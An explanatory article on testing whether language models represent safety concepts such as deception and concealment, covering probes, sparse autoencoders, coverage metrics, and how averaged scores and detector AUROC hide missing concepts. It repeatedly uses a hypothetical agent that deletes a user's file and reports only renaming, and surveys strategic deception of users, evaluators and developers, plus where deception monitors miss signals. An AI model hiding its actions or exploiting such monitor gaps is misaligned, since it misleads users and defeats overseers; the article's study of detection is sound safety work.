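# Checking that a language model represents safety-relevant concepts before it is deployed

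## What it means for a model to represent a concept, and what "coverage" measures

A language model is a neural network that computes, for any text, how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests what it writes. Interpretability research, which studies the numbers inside a network, also makes it possible to check whether the model internally represents concepts that matter for safety, such as deception and harm, and whether the developer's tools and tests would reveal those concepts. A concept here is a property, stated in words, that a text, a situation or an action may or may not have, such as "the speaker hides a fact from the listener". Reports of such checks often use the term "coverage", which can refer to the model, the tools or the tests.

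### From text to activations

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to every token's list, drawing partly on the lists of earlier tokens, so the numbers at the end of a sentence can carry information about how it began. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token.

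An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. In some of the models studied in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026), an activation has about 4,096 numbers. It is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space, written as a list of the same length. To project an activation onto a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the resulting number is reliably higher when a concept is present than when it is absent, the model represents the concept linearly.

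The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store high-level concepts in general this way. In symbols, the activation for a text $x$ is roughly a weighted sum

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j c_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $c_j(x)$ measures how far concept $j$ is present and $w_j$ is its direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give a reason to expect it. A typical layer begins with a linear operation, so a later layer can pick out a linearly stored concept in one step, whereas a concept stored in some more tangled form would take several. They regard non-linear storage as possible but generally inefficient.

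### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, which seems far too few for the range of subjects a language model can discuss. But the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with the dimension. A model that uses these directions to hold more concepts than it has dimensions holds those concepts in superposition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out that superposition is unavoidable if the linear hypothesis is right and the concepts outnumber the dimensions.

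Overlapping directions interfere with each other, so when one concept is present, the projections onto directions that overlap with its own also change a little. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five invented properties in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Interference matters less when properties are rare because two of them seldom appear in the same input.

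Evidence from language models is less direct. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 patterns of activity. But researchers choose the size of such a decomposition in advance, so the figure is not a count of what the layer holds. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress this limitation of such methods in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

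Superposition makes inspecting neurons one by one unlikely to work, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. It also means that a reading method may fail to find a concept that the model does represent. Shi and colleagues give a simple example in which two properties $a$ and $b$, each present with probability $p$, share a single dimension, and the activation is $h = a - b$. A decoder that reads positive values as $a$ and negative values as $b$ is wrong only when both are present. With $p = 0.01$, it accounts for about 99% of the variance of each property, while the best linear fit accounts for 50%, however rare the properties are. A classifier that puts a threshold on $h$ avoids this particular limit because a threshold is non-linear, so the scoring rule matters too. Since $h$ is zero both when the two properties are present and when they are both absent, no decoder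 can distinguish these cases. A real layer has many more dimensions, but the same problem could matter for safety concepts, since deception, concealment and harm may well occur together.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for a concept that someone has already put into words. Researchers collect texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, record the model's activations on both, and fit a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. In a linear probe, the classifier consists of a direction $w$ and an offset $b$. For an activation $x$, it estimates the probability that the concept is present as $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers then score the probe on texts that were not used to fit it.

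Probes can be very accurate. Chen and colleagues compared a linear probe, trained on labelled safe and unsafe inputs, with detectors that were trained only on safe ones and flagged anything unusual. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe input scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one (0.5 is guessing). Across six models, the probe scored between 0.972 and 0.993, and the two detectors Chen and colleagues designed scored between 0.762 and 0.937.

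A good score still leaves open whether the model does anything with the information. Shi and colleagues note that even networks with random weights, which have learned nothing at all, make many properties of their input readable by a linear probe. They therefore sort claims about a representation into six levels:

- *Representation*: some decoder does better with the activations than a predictor that ignores them.
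- *Accessibility*: a stated type of decoder, such as a linear one, recovers the property to a stated accuracy.
- *Identification*: the researcher has found the direction itself.
- *Functional substitution*: the model behaves as before when a reconstruction replaces the activation.
- *Causal deployment*: changing the property inside the model changes behaviour through the claimed route.
- *Mechanistic faithfulness*: the account predicts the results of interventions to which nobody fitted it.

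A successful probe is evidence only that a model represents a concept or that the concept is accessible. When a report says that a model "represents deception", it helps to check whether the evidence supports one of these claims or a stronger one.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild the model's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this form:

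$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{encoder:}\quad & z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})\\
\text{decoder:}\quad & \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}\\
\text{loss:}\quad & \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\|W_{dec,i}\|_2
\end{aligned}
$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and the ReLU function sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder multiplies each entry $z_i$ by its own direction $W_{dec,i}$ and adds the results to form the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the average loss over many activations. The squared term in the loss penalises reconstruction error, and the sum penalises nonzero entries in $z$, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each activation from few nonzero entries. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

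Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest had about 34 million entries, of which about 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. In all three, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance may therefore lie outside the dictionary, and a concept could be represented there. The dictionaries also cover only one layer, so they could miss a concept that forms in another.

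### Concept and feature

Each entry in an SAE's dictionary is a feature. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish features from concepts, and a coverage check depends on this distinction. A feature is a number that the network computes, and a concept is a quality, described in ordinary language, that an input may or may not have. A feature is interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) similarly distinguishes learned coordinates in a dictionary from concepts specified by a piece of text. Usage elsewhere is loose. Elhage and colleagues, who considered three definitions without committing to one, use "feature" for the property that the network represents. Shi and colleagues call the SAE's entries "latents" to avoid assuming that they match the properties the network represents.

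Training an SAE does not specify what each feature should represent. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label for it. The label is a hypothesis, and a feature labelled "deception" may actually respond to the word "lie" or to courtroom drama.

Concepts and features do not correspond one to one. In the smallest of Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries, a single feature responded to San Francisco. Two narrower features replaced it in the middle dictionary, and eleven did in the largest. A model can also specify a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

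### Three kinds of coverage

Suppose a developer has drawn up a list of concepts to check. *Model coverage* is the share of the list that the model represents. *Dictionary coverage* is the share for which the SAE has a working feature, meaning one that is active when the concept is present and inactive when it is absent. *Test coverage* is the share that the developer's test prompts exercise.

One safety-relevant concept is "the assistant hides from the user an action it has taken". For example, a model working as an agent might delete a document by mistake while tidying a user's folder, then report that it only renamed a few things.

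The model may represent this concept even if the dictionary has no feature for it. In that case, a probe trained on transcripts with and without concealment separates new transcripts well, but a search of the dictionary finds features for deleted files, apologies and secrecy in spy novels, and none that tracks concealment by the assistant. A monitor built on the dictionary would miss the concealment. Templeton and colleagues found a harmless example of this gap. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. Concepts that are rarer in the training text tend to need a larger dictionary.

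A dictionary can also have a good feature that the tests never activate. If the test set consists of single questions with single answers, the assistant takes no action and has nothing to hide, so even a perfect result is no evidence about concealment. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps by recording which SAE features ten common benchmarks activate. In the dictionary they used for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, were missing from all ten. Many of the least covered concepts concerned the assistant's own instructions and role. The ten benchmarks test facts, mathematics, reasoning and social bias, and a developer's safety tests might cover these concepts better. The result therefore shows that such gaps occur, but not how large they are in the tests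 a developer runs before release.

The tests may also exercise a concept that the model does not represent. Fifty well-made transcripts can give a weak model the opportunity to conceal a deletion, even though no probe at any layer separates its concealments from its honest mistakes. The model may still write a false report because such tasks usually end with a report of success. The tests would catch the false report, but a detector reading the activations would have no signal to use.

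If the developer applies the definitions strictly, a model's SAE cannot have a feature for a concept that the model does not represent. The SAE computes its features from the model's own activations, so a feature that really follows the concept is proof that the activations carry it, at least at the lowest level on Shi and colleagues' scale. Apparent exceptions usually have a mislabeled feature. The argument fails when the SAE was trained on a different model, and Bohacek and colleagues do use another model's SAE to evaluate models that lack their own.

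The three shares are also not interchangeable. If the model represents 36 of the 40 concepts on a list, the dictionary has working features for 22 and the tests exercise 30, then coverage is 90%, 55% or 75%, depending on which share is reported. The number of concepts covered in all three ways could be anywhere from 12 to 22, and finding the exact number requires a table with one row per concept.

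### Representing a concept and acting on it

A model needs some way to tell deceptive messages from honest ones if it is to help people recognise fraudulent invoices or summarise a novel with a liar in it, so a representation of deception is not by itself a warning sign. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking and dangerous content in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they artificially raised the activity of such features, the model's outputs changed accordingly. They caution against reading much into the features' existence, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The steering result shows that a feature can influence what the model writes when a researcher raises its activity. It doesn't show how often the feature becomes active in ordinary use, or whether it then reflects the model's own conduct or only the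 subject of the conversation.

The absence of a concept isn't reassuring either, because a model without a usable concept of concealment can still leave a deletion out of its report, as in the case above, and the developer then has one fewer way to notice. The presence of a concept is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, but it determines whether a detector of that concept has anything to detect.

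### What a developer can do with the answer

The most immediate use is choosing detectors. If a probe reads a concept reliably and the dictionary lacks a working feature for it, a monitor should rely on the probe. Peng and colleagues reach a similar view for broader reasons. They review two large comparisons in which SAEs failed to beat simple methods at detecting concepts named in advance, and argue that the strength of SAEs is finding concepts that nobody had thought to name. Chen and colleagues caution that new attacks and new kinds of harm keep appearing, and that a classifier trained on known examples may generalise poorly to them. Their high scores for the probe are good evidence that it detects harms like those it was trained on, but much weaker evidence that it detects other harms.

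Developers can use test coverage to decide which tests to write. Bohacek and colleagues recommend computing a score for every concept, then adding test items for the low-scoring concepts that the test set is meant to cover. They acknowledge that their method can find gaps only for concepts that the SAE represents. If the SAE's dictionary lacks a feature for a concept such as concealment, the method cannot show that the tests miss it, and the developer would have to read the test items or run a probe over them.

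A low coverage figure alone does not settle whether to delay a release, because much depends on what the model will be able to do. A missing feature for concealment matters little in a model that only translates menus. The case for waiting is much stronger when the model will have access to users' files, a probe shows that it represents concealment, no test has yet given it something to conceal, and nobody has checked a detector on realistic transcripts. The developer learns the last three facts from the coverage check and can address the last two before release by writing the transcripts and running them.

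## Why an average score can hide a missing concept

A single number is easier to compare between models than 40 separate results for 40 concepts. Test sets therefore usually come with an overall accuracy, SAEs with an average reconstruction error, and detectors with one AUROC for all harmful examples together. Each of these averages weights a concept by how often it occurs in the data. If the data contains few examples of an assistant concealing something, a model, SAE or detector can fail completely on that concept while the average hardly changes.

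### Benchmark accuracy

If a benchmark has $N$ items, of which $n_k$ concern concept $k$, and the model's accuracy on those items is $a_k$, its overall accuracy is

$$A = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, a_k$$

Take an invented benchmark of 10,000 items, 20 of which concern concealment. A model that answers 95% of the other items correctly and none of the 20 scores

$$A = \frac{9{,}980 \times 0.95 + 20 \times 0}{10{,}000} = 94.81\%$$

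If the model had also scored 95% on the concealment items, its total would have been 95%, only 0.19 percentage points higher. A fresh sample of 10,000 similar items would typically shift the total by about 0.22 points through chance alone, so nobody could recognise the failure from the total.

Averages also hide differences between much larger groups. MATH is a benchmark of competition problems in seven topics. In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested whether worked examples chosen by skill would help a 2023 version of GPT-4 solve these problems. With those examples, the model solved 53.88% of the problems overall, but 74.28% in pre-algebra and 27.02% in intermediate algebra. With a different set of examples, the overall score was 50.30% and the topic scores ranged from 23.4% to 71.6%, so the spread does not depend on one prompt. Bohacek and colleagues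 cite the result as a warning about aggregate scores. A reader who sees an overall score of 54% might at least suspect that the model is weak somewhere, but would have no such reason with a score of 94.81%.

Models with similar overall scores on a safety benchmark can also differ on particular topics. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, compared three recent open-weight models whose overall rates of unsafe responses were between 18.6% and 20.9%. On radiological and nuclear topics, their rates ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. Scores for broad categories can hide differences too. The three models' rates were within 0.3 percentage points of each other on crime and violence, but 8.3 points apart on animal welfare, a subcategory of crime and violence.

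### What a clean result on a few items proves

Suppose the developer tests concealment separately, runs 20 trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{20}$. The 95% upper bound is the largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5%. For $n$ trials,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

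With $n = 20$ this gives 13.9%. A model that fails one time in ten would pass such a test about 12% of the time. To bring the bound down to 1%, the developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

which means 299 trials without a failure. A bound of 0.1% takes 2,995. A good approximation is $3/n$, known as the rule of three, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

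By the same formula and at the same confidence, a model that gets all 20 items wrong has a true accuracy of at most 13.9%. Twenty items are therefore enough to detect a total failure, but far too few to rule out occasional errors.

These counts assume independent trials, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. Kaur gives the usual correction, which is to divide $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts in each family and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. For families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so a developer would need roughly 570 prompts to match 299 independent ones. She calls this an approximation and recommends modeling the dependence for the final interval.

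The score also depends on what the developer counts. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

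Repeated sampling of each prompt can uncover failures that a category score misses. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three samples, and category scores looked high for every model. The failures were concentrated in a small set of prompts. A prompt that produces no failure in three samples could still have a failure rate of up to 63%. Well-trained models may fail far less often. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives a rate of one in a million as an example, and ten samples per prompt would almost never reveal a failure that rare. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. The bound would apply only to prompts like those in the test, and users may write different ones.

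### Reconstruction error

An SAE's reconstruction error is an average over tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular safety concept. Suppose a concept is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, where it adds a vector of size $s$ along a direction $d$ of length one. Let $m$ be the mean of $s^2$ over those tokens. If an SAE has a perfect feature for the concept, call its remaining error $e$. Deleting the feature changes the error to $e + s\,d$, with $s = 0$ wherever the concept is absent, and the average squared error becomes

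$$E\|e + s\,d\|^2 = E\|e\|^2 + 2\,E[s\,(e \cdot d)] + E[s^2]$$

The last term equals $p\,m$. The middle term is zero if the remaining error has no consistent tendency to point along $d$ when the concept is present, and in that case deleting the feature raises the average error by $p\,m$. An SAE trained without the feature can do better, because other features may capture part of the concept, so missing the feature raises the average error by at most about $p\,m$.

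Suppose a concept occurs on one token in a million and, on that token, contributes a tenth of the average variance of the activations. An SAE that misses the concept would explain 0.00001 percentage points less of the variance, for example 64.99999% instead of 65%. No published figure has enough decimal places to show the difference.

The same arithmetic influences what an SAE learns. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) analyse a simplified case in which each concept is either fully present or absent. When a concept is present, giving it its own feature replaces a reconstruction error of 1 with a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$. This lowers the average loss by $p(1-\lambda)$, where $p$ is how often the concept occurs, so an SAE with room for $N$ features does best by learning the $N$ most frequent concepts. Michaud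 and colleagues assume that concepts lie at right angles to one another and that each feature responds to only one concept, and they acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions. They also describe a worse possibility, in which a common concept with several dimensions, such as a position on a circle, takes up features that could have represented rarer concepts. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts, but they leave open whether real SAEs behave this way.

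Changing the average is one remedy. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, continued the training of general SAEs on text about a chosen subject, which raises $p$ for its concepts. They also tried a "tilted" loss, which replaces the mean of the losses $L_i$ on $N$ tokens with

$$\frac{1}{t}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

As $t$ approaches zero, the tilted loss approaches the ordinary mean, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest single loss. If 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 10, the mean is 1.009, but the tilted loss with $t = 1$ is 3.2. A rare, badly reconstructed concept therefore noticeably affects training. Muhamed and colleagues report that tilting gives broader coverage of rare concepts but somewhat less precise control over individual ones.

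### Detector scores and false alarms

A pooled AUROC compares the harmful examples of all concepts, mixed together, with harmless ones. If a fraction $w_k$ of the harmful examples belongs to concept $k$, and every concept is compared with the same harmless examples, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_k w_k\, \text{AUROC}_k$$

Suppose a test set has 50 harmful examples for each of 20 concepts, and a detector scores 0.99 on 19 of the concepts but only 0.5 on concealment. The pooled score is $0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.966$. Most readers would consider that excellent, even though the detector does no better than chance on concealment.

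A high AUROC for concealment itself would still not make the detector usable, because AUROC compares one harmful example with one harmless example and doesn't account for how rare the behaviour is. Suppose an assistant conceals something in one conversation out of 10,000, and a detector flags 90% of those conversations and 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, the detector flags 90 of the 100 that involve concealment and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%. To confirm that rate, the developer would need about 33,000 honest conversations without a false alarm, by the same calculation as for failures.

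### Hidden subgroups in image classifiers

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined this problem in a model that detects a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Its overall AUROC was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on those without one, so the model was weakest on untreated patients, whose lives are most at risk. About 80% of the positive cases had a drain, which would give a weighted average of 0.91 rather than 0.87. The three figures therefore probably don't rest on exactly the same negative images, but the gap between the subgroups is still large.

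If most of a deception detector's deceptive training examples contained words such as "secret", the detector could do well on examples with those words and badly on less explicit concealment. Both kinds of example would be labelled "deception", so an average score could hide the failure.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also labelled subgroups in advance, and found that a hip-fracture model with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% detected only 90.0% of subtle fractures. Labelling works only for subgroups somebody has thought of, so they also tried clustering a model's activations. This partly separated X-rays with drains from those without, but found no useful division in a set of bone X-rays.

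Later in 2019, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured accuracy on the group, out of several known ones, where the model did worst. One of their three data sets contains photographs of water birds and land birds, most of them against a matching background. The smallest group, water birds against a land background, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. The other two data sets concern hair colour in portraits of celebrities and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with "group DRO", which minimises the loss on the group where it is highest.

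| Data set | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO, stopped early: average | Group DRO, stopped early: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The average score fell by one to four points, while the worst group's score rose by 12 to 47. Gains this large required stopping training early or penalising large weights, because a large network trained to the end fits nearly every training example in every group, leaving almost no worst-group training loss to reduce.

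Group DRO requires a group label for each training example. Later methods reduce the need for these labels, for example by giving extra weight to difficult examples or by retraining only the last layer. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), these methods still tend to depend on someone being able to define the relevant groups, and the information in medical records is often incomplete. Clustering does not fully solve this problem. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training tends to make networks insensitive to irrelevant variation in an image, so a subgroup defined by such variation may leave little trace in the activations. In a concept check, the developer's list of concepts serves as the group labels, so a concept missing from the list gets no separate score.

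### Ways of reporting each concept

In the invented benchmark, suppose the 9,980 items that do not concern concealment are divided among 39 other concepts, with 95% accuracy on each. The same answers then give very different headline figures:

| What the developer reports | Result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average over items | 94.81% | Rare concepts have almost no weight |
| Average over concepts, equally weighted | 92.6% | One failure among 40 still looks minor |
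| Score of the worst concept | 0% | Small samples can make it low by chance |
| Table of all concepts with counts | 40 rows, including 0 of 20 | Long, and some rows look bad by chance |

Weighting every concept equally raises concealment's share of the average score from 0.2% to 2.5%, which is still easy to overlook. Equal weighting also makes little difference in Didolkar and colleagues' results on MATH, where the average is 51.3% with the seven topics weighted equally and 53.88% over all problems. It also makes the average noisier, because a concept with 20 items counts as much as one with 2,000.

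The worst-concept score is the only single figure in the table that shows the failure, but it depends heavily on sample size. If a model's true accuracy were 95% on all 40 concepts and each had 20 items, its worst concept would score 85% or lower in about 96% of such tests. Setting a minimum number of items per concept reduces this problem. The minimum depends on the claim. To claim that the failure rate on a concept is below 1%, a developer needs at least 299 items for it. Forty concepts would require 11,960 items, and people would have to write and check many of them by hand.

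A table with counts is the most informative option, provided it counts only the items that received a score. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a small Portuguese-language model, reports that the language model used as a judge refused to score two of the six items in the safety category. The developers' software averaged the remaining four without any warning. They later found the same omission in all eight earlier result files from that benchmark, and they now print the number of scored items beside each result.

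### False alarms among many small groups

Dividing a test set into many groups creates many opportunities for a bad result by chance. Suppose a developer tests each of 40 concepts for a score below the expected 95% and flags it when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this bad if nothing is wrong. Even if the model is equally good at everything, the chance of at least one false flag can reach

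$$1 - 0.95^{40} = 87\%$$

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving $0.05/40 = 0.00125$. This keeps the chance of any false flag below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses somewhat fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/40$, the next with $0.05/39$ and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

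Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real weaknesses harder to detect. Without the correction, the test flags a concept with 20 items when the model answers 16 or fewer correctly. With the Bonferroni correction, it flags the concept only at 14 or fewer. The concealment score of 0 out of 20 is far below both thresholds, but the stricter test would usually miss a concept on which the model's true accuracy is 80%.

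The widest gap Li and colleagues found between two models was on radiological and nuclear topics, 11.6% against 26.0%. If their 3,489 prompts are spread evenly over the 34 categories at that level, each category has about 100, and the difference has a p-value of roughly 0.007. But with 34 categories and three pairs of models, there are 102 possible comparisons, which puts the Bonferroni threshold near 0.0005. The figures are therefore weak evidence about that topic. All three models answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt might give a clearer result.

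*PresenceBench* (2026) tests how models adapt to a user's state. Under one set of instructions, the models failed a basic safety requirement in 6 of 72 cases, compared with 1 of 72 without the instructions. The p-value was 0.116 before Holm's correction and 0.579 after it. The paper reasonably treats the difference as a hypothesis to test and does not claim a safety cost. However, the result is not evidence that the instructions are safe either, because the 95% interval runs from a 0.6-point improvement to a 15.7-point deterioration.

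Correcting for the number of concepts tested also affects claims that concepts have passed. To be 95% confident that every concept marked "below 1%" really is, however many receive that mark, a developer needs 666 clean trials per concept instead of 299, or 26,640 for all 40. The single claim that all 40 are below 1% needs only 299 each, because making that claim falsely would require a bad concept to pass, and a bad concept has at most a 5% chance of passing.

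Testing in two rounds requires fewer items. The developer flags concepts at the lenient threshold, accepting a couple of false alarms, and then writes a few hundred new items for the flagged concepts alone. The second round has to use only the new items, because the concepts were flagged for low scores on the first items, and some of those scores were low by chance. If three concepts are flagged, the developer divides the threshold by three instead of 40. Concepts that passed the first round still have only the weak bound that 20 items can give.

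## Defining deception, harm and the other concepts to be checked

The calculations so far assumed a list of 40 concepts. To draw up such a list, a developer must decide which concepts to include, how broad each one should be and which examples count. These choices affect every later result. For example, if the developer counts honest mistakes as deception, a probe trained on those labels will detect mistakes as well as deception.

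### What counts as deception

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) defines deception as outputs that "systematically induce or maintain false beliefs in recipients". The definition makes no assumption about whether models have beliefs or intentions, so it covers invented citations as well as planned lies. It needs refining before anyone can use it to label examples, because "systematically" describes a pattern across many outputs, whereas a probe needs a label for each text. The definition also includes false statements that the model has no information against, and in those cases the activations may contain nothing for a probe to find.

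The paper's taxonomy describes each case of deception in four ways:

- *Mechanism*: fabrication means stating something false, omission means leaving out relevant true information, and pragmatic distortion means misleading someone with statements that are technically true.
- *Object*: the deception may concern facts about the world, the model's confidence, its reasoning, its sources, its capabilities, its future actions or its goals.
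- *Type*: behavioural deception is a side effect of training, while a model engaged in strategic deception selects the misleading output because it advances an objective.
- *Audience*: the model may mislead users, the people who evaluate it, or its developers and their training process.

Suppose a model falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. It may have no accurate information and produce a plausible sentence, or it may have learned in training that agreeing with users earns approval. Either case would be behavioural deception. If the model is trying to keep the user engaged and the false belief helps, the deception is strategic. Shi and colleagues call deception strategic only when there is evidence that the model has an objective, represents that misleading the user would advance it, and selected the output for that reason.

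The sentence is the same in every case, so nobody can label its type from the text alone. A developer can check that the model answers the question correctly when it has no incentive to mislead, then compare that answer with the one it gives when it has an incentive. The paper also suggests looking for evidence in the model's internal representations. Using that evidence to label examples for a coverage check would be circular, because the labels are supposed to test independently whether a probe can read those representations.

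### Text about deception and deceptive text

A text can discuss deception without misleading anyone, and an assistant can mislead a user without mentioning deception. A test set needs all four combinations:

| | The assistant misleads the user | The assistant is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Deception is the subject | It says an invoice is genuine after its own check found a fraud | It summarises a novel whose narrator lies |
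| Deception is not the subject | It reports six renamed files and leaves out a deletion | It reports six renamed files, which is all it did |

If the developer trains a probe only on fraudulent invoices and honest file reports, the probe can score perfectly by detecting whether a text is about invoices or files. It would then flag the summary of the novel and miss the deletion.

A transcript in which an assistant deceives is also different from a case in which the model under test deceives. If a researcher wrote the misleading reply and the model only reads it, the model's activations may represent deception by somebody else. Such transcripts are much easier to produce in large numbers and are reasonable training data, but testing a claim about the model's own conduct requires at least some transcripts that the model generated itself.

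### What deception benchmarks test

Shi and colleagues classified 50 existing benchmarks with their taxonomy. Their main finding is that most benchmarks test for false statements and few test for the alternatives. The counts below come from the paper's benchmark-by-benchmark tables, which differ slightly from the totals in its text. A benchmark can test more than one mechanism.

| Type | Benchmarks | Fabrication | Omission | Pragmatic distortion |
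|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 30 | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategic | 19 | 19 | 8 | 2 |
| Ambiguous | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's text says that every benchmark tests fabrication, but its tables show one exception, AbstentionBench, which measures whether models decline questions that have no good answer. Only three benchmarks touch on pragmatic distortion, and none makes it the main subject.

The benchmarks cover the objects just as unevenly. Facts about the world are covered by 21 benchmarks and the model's confidence by 13, but its future actions are covered by only four and its sources by three. The three on sources all test for fabricated or inaccurate citations, and none tests whether a model admits that it answered from memory when the user thinks it consulted a document.

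Only eight benchmarks cover deceiving evaluators, and three cover deceiving developers or the training process. A pre-release check depends heavily on both groups because a model that misleads its evaluators could make the other results unreliable.

When the assistant deletes a document and reports only the renamed files, the mechanism is omission and the object is events in the world. The tables list three benchmarks that cover both: a set of negotiation games, a social deduction game based on Werewolf, and a simulation of open-ended conversations. A fourth, on scheming, covers several objects that the tables do not specify. All four benchmarks concern goal-directed deception, so they could easily miss a careless omission in a routine status report. A developer who wants to test for this will probably have to write new items. Shi and colleagues suggest starting from existing tests of factual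 claims and adding versions that check whether the model reports all the relevant facts and whether its framing misleads.

The survey's object categories come from what existing benchmarks and studies measure. If researchers have overlooked some object of deception altogether, it will be missing from the taxonomy too, and the survey cannot reveal the gap.

### Two ways to list harms

Developers often base their initial list of harms on an expert taxonomy or a policy document. The taxonomy for AILuminate, a family of AI benchmarks from the nonprofit MLCommons, has 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy and defamation. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;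 loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

| | AILuminate | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| What a category describes | The subject of an unacceptable response | A large-scale harm that a model could cause |
| Weapons of mass destruction | One category, which also includes high-yield explosives | One of the four specified risks |
| Hacking | One example within nonviolent crimes | One of the four specified risks |
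| Loss of control over a model | No category | One of the four specified risks |
| Hate and privacy | A category each | Examples to consider when identifying further risks |
| Deception by the model | No category | Part of both loss of control and harmful manipulation |

The lists differ largely because they serve different purposes. AILuminate's safety benchmark is for general-purpose chat systems, and its first full version judges single responses to single prompts. The EU code applies to a small number of developers and covers risks from the most advanced capabilities. A developer who used only one list would miss some concepts, such as resistance to being shut down, which AILuminate's list omits, or defamation, which is not among the code's four risks.

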